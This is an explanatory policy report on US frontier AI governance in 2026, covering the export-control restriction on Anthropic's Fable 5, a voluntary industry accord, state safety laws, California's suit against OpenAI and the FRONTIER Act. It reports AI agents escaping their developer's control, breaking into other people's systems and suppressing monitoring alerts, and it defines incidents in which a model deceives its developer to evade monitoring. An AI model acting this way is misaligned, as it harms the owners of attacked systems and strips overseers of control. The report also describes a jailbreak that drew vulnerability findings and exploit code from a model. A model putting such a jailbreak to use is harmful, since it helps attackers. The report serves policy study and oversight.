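On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished in late September, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not tell what a developer agrees to by taking part, or what happens if government testers find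 something alarming.

### The Fable 5 restriction

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

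Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

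Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by turning off both models for everyone. Although the rule was about foreigners, Americans also lost access to the model, including security staff who were using it to protect their own systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

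*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks, who defended the government's decision, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known.

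Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the test was sensible. If anyone could get the same help from a model still on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. The test doesn't rule out a worse jailbreak that nobody had reported, and Anthropic expects people to find some eventually.

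The government could also have raised problems earlier. Anthropic says that American officials, Britain's AISI and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But nobody had agreed in advance how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

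### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. It had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, it had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

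Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But he restricted foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. He also cited a part of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

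A larger difficulty is that a person using Fable 5 doesn't receive the model. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That rule clearly could apply if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the model's weights, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But an ordinary user only sends a question to Anthropic's computers, where the weights stay, and gets an answer back.

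Several earlier decisions suggest this isn't an export. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology isn't enough to count as a release. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program isn't an export under the rules either, even though an expert could painstakingly work out the original code from it.

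The government has two main replies. The first is that a foreign company can get some of what the weights contain through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The second, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use restricted items such as tools for cyberattacks. This might justify blocking particular answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

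In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The vote is also some evidence against the government's reading, because the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if the law already covered such use.

Rozenshtein judged the legal theory plausible on June 15, before the letter was public. Lawyers who read the letter were more critical. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, thought it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API lets other software use a model.) Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on June 23, arguing in part that the law doesn't support treating access as a release.

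### How the restriction ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the rest of the restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days of controls.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often, especially during routine programming. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old ones, the government's need to withdraw the model is harder to explain.

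Lutnick wrote in his June 30 letter that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government tests. It offered the early access as part of a settlement that let it sell its product again, although an order four weeks earlier had made such access voluntary.

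Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same thing. The scale could help officials decide when to act, but the government would still need to choose what score justifies withdrawing a model.

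### The due-process criticism

Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe models. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for this power, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected to the procedure. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said it hadn't received one.

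Representatives Obernolte, Sam Liccardo, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick a dozen questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know who had tested the model, whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires before officials control an emerging technology.

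At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export-control bureau, said the restriction had gone through no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI did that kind of assessment for the department.

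The best defense of what Lutnick did is that it was fast. If a model were helping people attack banks or hospitals, a month of public comment would be too long to wait. But a government can act first and still give the company a fair hearing soon afterward. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately in an emergency, and the airline can then appeal to a separate board, which has 60 days to decide.

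Anthropic had no comparable appeal. Congress exempted actions under the 2018 export law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. According to Spencer Fane, the June 30 letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and doesn't promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers whose businesses depended on the models had no part in the process either.

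The restriction also raised a question of equal treatment, because Lutnick applied it only to Anthropic although other companies sold models that could do what the Amazon researchers had shown. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War, and Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. These facts don't prove that officials were punishing the company, but a published standard would have made it easier for them to show that they weren't.

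### What other powers does the government have?

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate if it didn't volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Companies may not feel that the path is voluntary when they hear this from the official who can restrict their exports. Spencer Fane also reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, after a request from the government.

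The government can also use its power as a buyer. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. The company had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation in early June. A court case over the designation was still unresolved that month.

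A company given such a label can lose a great deal of business, because military contractors may have to stop using its products for defense work. But it can still train models and sell them to everyone else. The government used the label against a developer that wanted tighter limits on its model than the military did, which is the reverse of what supporters of safety regulation want. Procurement rules could also promote safety if agencies bought only from developers that passed an outside audit, though this would work best on companies that want federal contracts.

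The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose his reporting duty, also lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. That power is better suited to obtaining a model than to blocking one. In the February dispute, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms.

Sanctions law gives the president wide control over dealings with foreigners in a national emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions law is an even weaker basis than export controls for a restriction like the one on Fable 5. Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A 2019 order on foreign threats to communications technology also fits poorly because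 it was written with imports in mind.

Finally, prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases, including those in which someone uses AI agents to break into a computer system. These prosecutions target people who misuse a model, so they offer little help with incidents like the one at OpenAI in July.

### The accord of September 29

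By September, the July attack on Hugging Face and warnings from Amodei and others had put the White House under pressure to act. On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. The other signers were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk of SpaceX. The same day, an objection in the Senate blocked an AI bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

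The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent external auditor to check whether those controls worked. Each would form a board committee to review the reports of its internal and external auditors. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also said they would work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

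The accord's structure resembles corporate accounting, in which managers keep controls over the company's money, an outside firm examines those controls, and a committee of directors reads the results. But federal law requires public companies to be audited, a regulator inspects the auditors, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for failing to do what they promised under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

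The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face a case. The case would be about the false claim, so the company could avoid the risk by openly leaving the accord.

The accord's signers also agreed that Congress or regulators might eventually have good reason to make its steps compulsory, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. They set no date for doing so and no test for when it would be justified.

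Trump said that day that he might appoint a board of about ten people to watch over the industry, and that he would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC. Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group has 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Democrats will control Congress by then.

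The task force has since taken charge of implementing the accord. On December 3 its members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce by then how it will implement controls that monitor for misaligned behavior, including models accessing systems they shouldn't. By January 31 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance.

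The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. The order is a little odd, however, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. The standards are also internal, so a company that sets itself a low standard could pass its audit without being very safe. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations are meant to address this weakness. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still described the accord as "nonbinding" after the December meeting.

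### Why do Trump and Johnson favor self-regulation?

Trump argues for letting AI companies police themselves partly because he expects the country to gain so much from AI. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did. He credits AI companies with "unbelievable growth", and their spending on data centers has helped the economy and the stock market. He also sees AI as a race with China that has no "second place". On this view, even a modest delay could do great harm.

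He argues that companies left alone would be careful enough because they "understand that they have to self-police". This argument has some merit. A disaster could ruin a developer's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and bring on the regulation it wants to avoid, and the people who build a model usually know more about it than any official.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined Trump at the September meeting, similarly argues that developers can slow down on their own if they want to and that a moratorium would help China. Neither point is a reason for Congress not to require audits, which all six companies have now agreed to.

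Critics reply that competition rewards companies that take more risks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve.

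The companies' record partly supports the critics. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to, and several had earlier weakened their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, so it would not automatically apply to a new developer that reached the frontier next year.

Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more sympathetic and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. The accord has also moved faster than a law probably would have. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days after passage just to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

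The administration's conduct makes pure self-regulation harder to defend. In June, officials didn't trust Anthropic's judgment about Fable 5 and used an export law to overrule it. Kessler has since warned other developers that he could do the same to them, while telling Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Developers now face the possibility that the government will stop a release, with no published rules on how to avoid it. Anthropic, the only company this has happened to, wants Congress to write such rules and apply them equally to every frontier developer.

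## What do state laws already require?

Congress hasn't written such rules, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. These laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. They also require all frontier developers to report certain accidents. None of the laws requires state approval before a model is released or sets a limit on acceptable risk.

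As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois gives developers another year before requiring a safety framework or an audit. New York's legislature has replaced the original text of its law with one closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

The three laws now match word for word in many places. The law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model emerging among the states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. A developer could probably write one framework that satisfies all three states, but it would have to meet different deadlines and file with different offices.

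The table follows the wording of the statutes. The California text comes from an archived copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York text from the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois text from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
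|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit: January 1, 2028) |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
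| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |

### Who has to do what

All three laws use the 10²⁶ compute threshold to define a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

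A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it applies in that case, how it uses outside testers, how it guards unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A company could still drop a pledge to pause development, as several have, but it would have to explain why.

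Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller company's report can be basic, covering things like the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. No public report is due while a company uses a model only internally, but a large developer must then send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months.

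Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that ignored these duties.

New York and Illinois add a filing requirement. A large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials, and pays a share of the program's running costs. This is closer to registering a business than to getting a license, since officials don't judge whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day.

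### Which incidents count?

The deadlines differ by more than the table shows because they run from different events. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. If a company has good evidence of an incident on March 1 and confirms it on March 10, New York and Illinois would require a report by March 4, while in California the company could argue that it had until March 25. All three states require a warning to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

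The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in each state, and it is narrow. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

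These laws wouldn't require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen a leading model's weights if nobody was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face might not count either. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, which requires deception, and agents can break through a company's controls without deceiving it. OpenAI's later discovery that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts comes closer to qualifying, but the state would still have to show that the behavior raised the risk of a catastrophe.

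The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and $3 million is at most 0.6%. The total could be higher, because the state laws don't clearly cap the penalties for a continuing violation at a daily amount, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. But a fine is unlikely to deter a developer that expects to earn billions from an early release, and the bad publicity might matter more.

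### What has California's law produced?

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little public evidence about how well it works. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, starting on January 1, 2027. Its entry on the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no reports filed yet. The state's technology department must also recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

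The safety frameworks are public, but most of the leading companies had one before the law required it. California's legislature acknowledged this in the statute and said the problem was that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information. The law has made the frameworks mandatory, and a company can now be fined for breaking its own, but the law has done less to make them informative.

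xAI's cursory framework is the clearest example. Bullock says competitors' frameworks typically meet a higher standard of openness. OpenAI's, for instance, says which abilities would lead it to hold back a model. xAI can comply with much less because SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company could write that it tests for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards where appropriate, without naming a test or saying what result would worry it. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

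The law gives companies a reason to be vague, though customers and employees may prefer a company that explains itself. If a developer promises to run a particular test before every release, the attorney general can seek a fine when it skips the test. It is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to test "appropriately".

New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" should help, and the state's new office can write rules, including ones that require companies to publish more. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could, partly because the Constitution limits what one state can do to companies in another.

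### Will the Illinois audits work?

Illinois is the only state that will require outside audits of developers' compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any significant departures, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

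Bullock's main worry is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors that want the work will compete to cause their customers the least trouble, so he expects standards to fall. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency.

The Illinois legislature's rules partly protect an auditor's independence from the developer it audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the report must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different auditor the year after a critical one.

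A regulator could deal with this by licensing auditors, setting minimum standards for their work, or making companies keep the same auditor for several years. But SB 315 gives Illinois officials no general power to write such rules. The statute requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence". Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, but frontier AI has no standard external audit. Bullock thinks the main deterrent to hiring a lenient auditor would be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something goes wrong.

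He considers the law's audit provisions well designed and doesn't blame the people who drafted it. He thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complicated technical program for companies based elsewhere. The developers' fees could pay for more staff, but they won't give the staff the power to write rules.

The Illinois audit also checks only compliance, so even an honest and capable auditor might have to pass a developer whose framework requires little. Virginia has started to study a system of independent verification organizations, which the FRONTIER Act would also use.

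States respond to such criticism by saying that Washington has offered no binding alternative. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Apart from the state laws, nothing in force imposes binding duties written for frontier safety. The September accord and the June order's testing program are both voluntary.

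California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, but only if that standard required comparable audits. So far Congress hasn't passed such a standard, and much of its debate has been about whether to override the state laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

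On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed test environment and without proper oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the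 attack days later.

Bonta also lists later discoveries, including intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information and an attack on OpenAI's systems in which agents gained administrator access. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

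On the complaint's first page, Bonta cites two general laws, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI falsely told customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments and watched them closely. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He argues that the experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them.

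He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a negligible amount for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

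OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

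Other companies' problems could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't rebut the claim that it misled people about those precautions. Its openness after July is a better point. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 weakens that point, unless many of the undisclosed incidents were trivial.

The suit shows that general law can reach conduct that a specific statute may miss. Bonta doesn't have to prove that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and SB 53 expressly leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place. He can also seek a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for a breach of its safety duties.

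Other states have taken a similar approach. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over the safety of ChatGPT on grounds including consumer protection law, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). After the July attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes. Bonta had used a different kind of leverage in 2025, when OpenAI, which began as a charity, needed to restructure. Nine months before the attack, he said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized".

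General law has drawbacks for regulating AI testing. No statute specifies how secure a test environment must be, so the court would have to decide that from conflicting expert testimony. An order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company that had said less about safety would be harder to sue. These cases can also be slow. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, in a case that came to rest on public nuisance, and the companies settled in 2019.

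## What would the transparency and audit bills require?

A federal statute could settle in advance some questions that these lawsuits leave to judges, such as which risks a developer must manage and who checks its work. Obernolte and Trahan have written the most developed plan for doing this through published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. They released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill in July. On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions on her own, and three other House members outlined a stricter alternative.

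### The June draft and its missing power

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three of its 45 sections contain the main rules for frontier developers, and many of the rest cover other subjects, including AI education and research computing.

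Section 102 would move CAISI out of NIST, which doesn't regulate companies, and authorize $100 million a year for it. CAISI now tests models only by agreement, but it would become something close to a regulator, running the programs that the other two sections create.

Section 111 covers transparency, and Bullock notes that some of it copies California's SB 53 almost word for word. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework. Those with more than $50 million would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The section's main advance on California's law is to let the Commerce Department make rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of what companies publish. Under such rules, a framework as cursory as xAI's might no longer be enough.

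Under Section 112, a large developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois's auditors will check only compliance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry resistance, including a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

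Bullock thought the regime wasn't aggressive enough in one respect. CAISI could penalize a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records. But if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate in a twice-yearly report, nothing in the draft clearly required the developer to improve them. CAISI might have tried to fill the gap with its general power to write rules, but courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read such powers broadly. Bullock wanted Congress to give CAISI explicit power in the statute to require improvements.

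The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supported the draft and argued that it "has teeth" because an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. But a judge enforcing a statute can normally block only conduct that violates it, and it wasn't clear that releasing a model against a verifier's advice would have violated the draft's terms.

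### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of GAAIA as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, in charge. The sponsors' summary of the bill's nine sections doesn't mention a budget for the new office.

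The version before the U.S. House sorts developers into three tiers. Every company in the table has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above theirs.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and on incidents |
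| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, confidential reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. Both tests count totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. AI spending includes development, training, security and evaluation. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers.

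Three hypothetical companies illustrate the tiers. Each has trained a frontier model. Over the past 36 months, Alder has earned $60 billion and spent $45 billion on AI, so it is in the top tier. Birch has spent $15 billion but earned only $3 billion. It meets the top tier's $10 billion spending threshold but not its $5 billion revenue threshold, so it is a large developer and doesn't need an IVO. Cedar has spent $4 billion of its investors' money and earned $20 million. It is in the lowest tier and needs neither an IVO nor a safety framework.

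The measurement period can change the result. If Birch had earned $3 billion *a year*, its 36-month total would be $9 billion, putting it in the top tier.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the bill, defended the tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The spending test already largely spares them, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI is not a small business. The revenue test mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that have few customers, and their models could be as dangerous as anyone else's. The Under Secretary couldn't fix this with a rule, because the bill lets that official raise the revenue thresholds but not lower them.

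The bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a parent that owns a developer directly, which the sponsors presumably didn't intend.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

The framework, the audits and the IVO's work all concern catastrophic risk. The bill keeps California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the first figure as "50+", but the bill's wording requires at least 51 victims.

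The model must also have done one of three things. The first is giving help, of a kind that isn't publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

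GAAIA didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If AI agents stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, the $1.2 billion total would reach the threshold only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. The bill also excludes falls in share prices. An attack that destroyed $300 million worth of data and cut the victim's market value by $20 billion would count as $300 million in damage.

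### Frameworks, annual audits and registration

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would be due a year after the law passes or 90 days after the developer qualifies as large, whichever is later.

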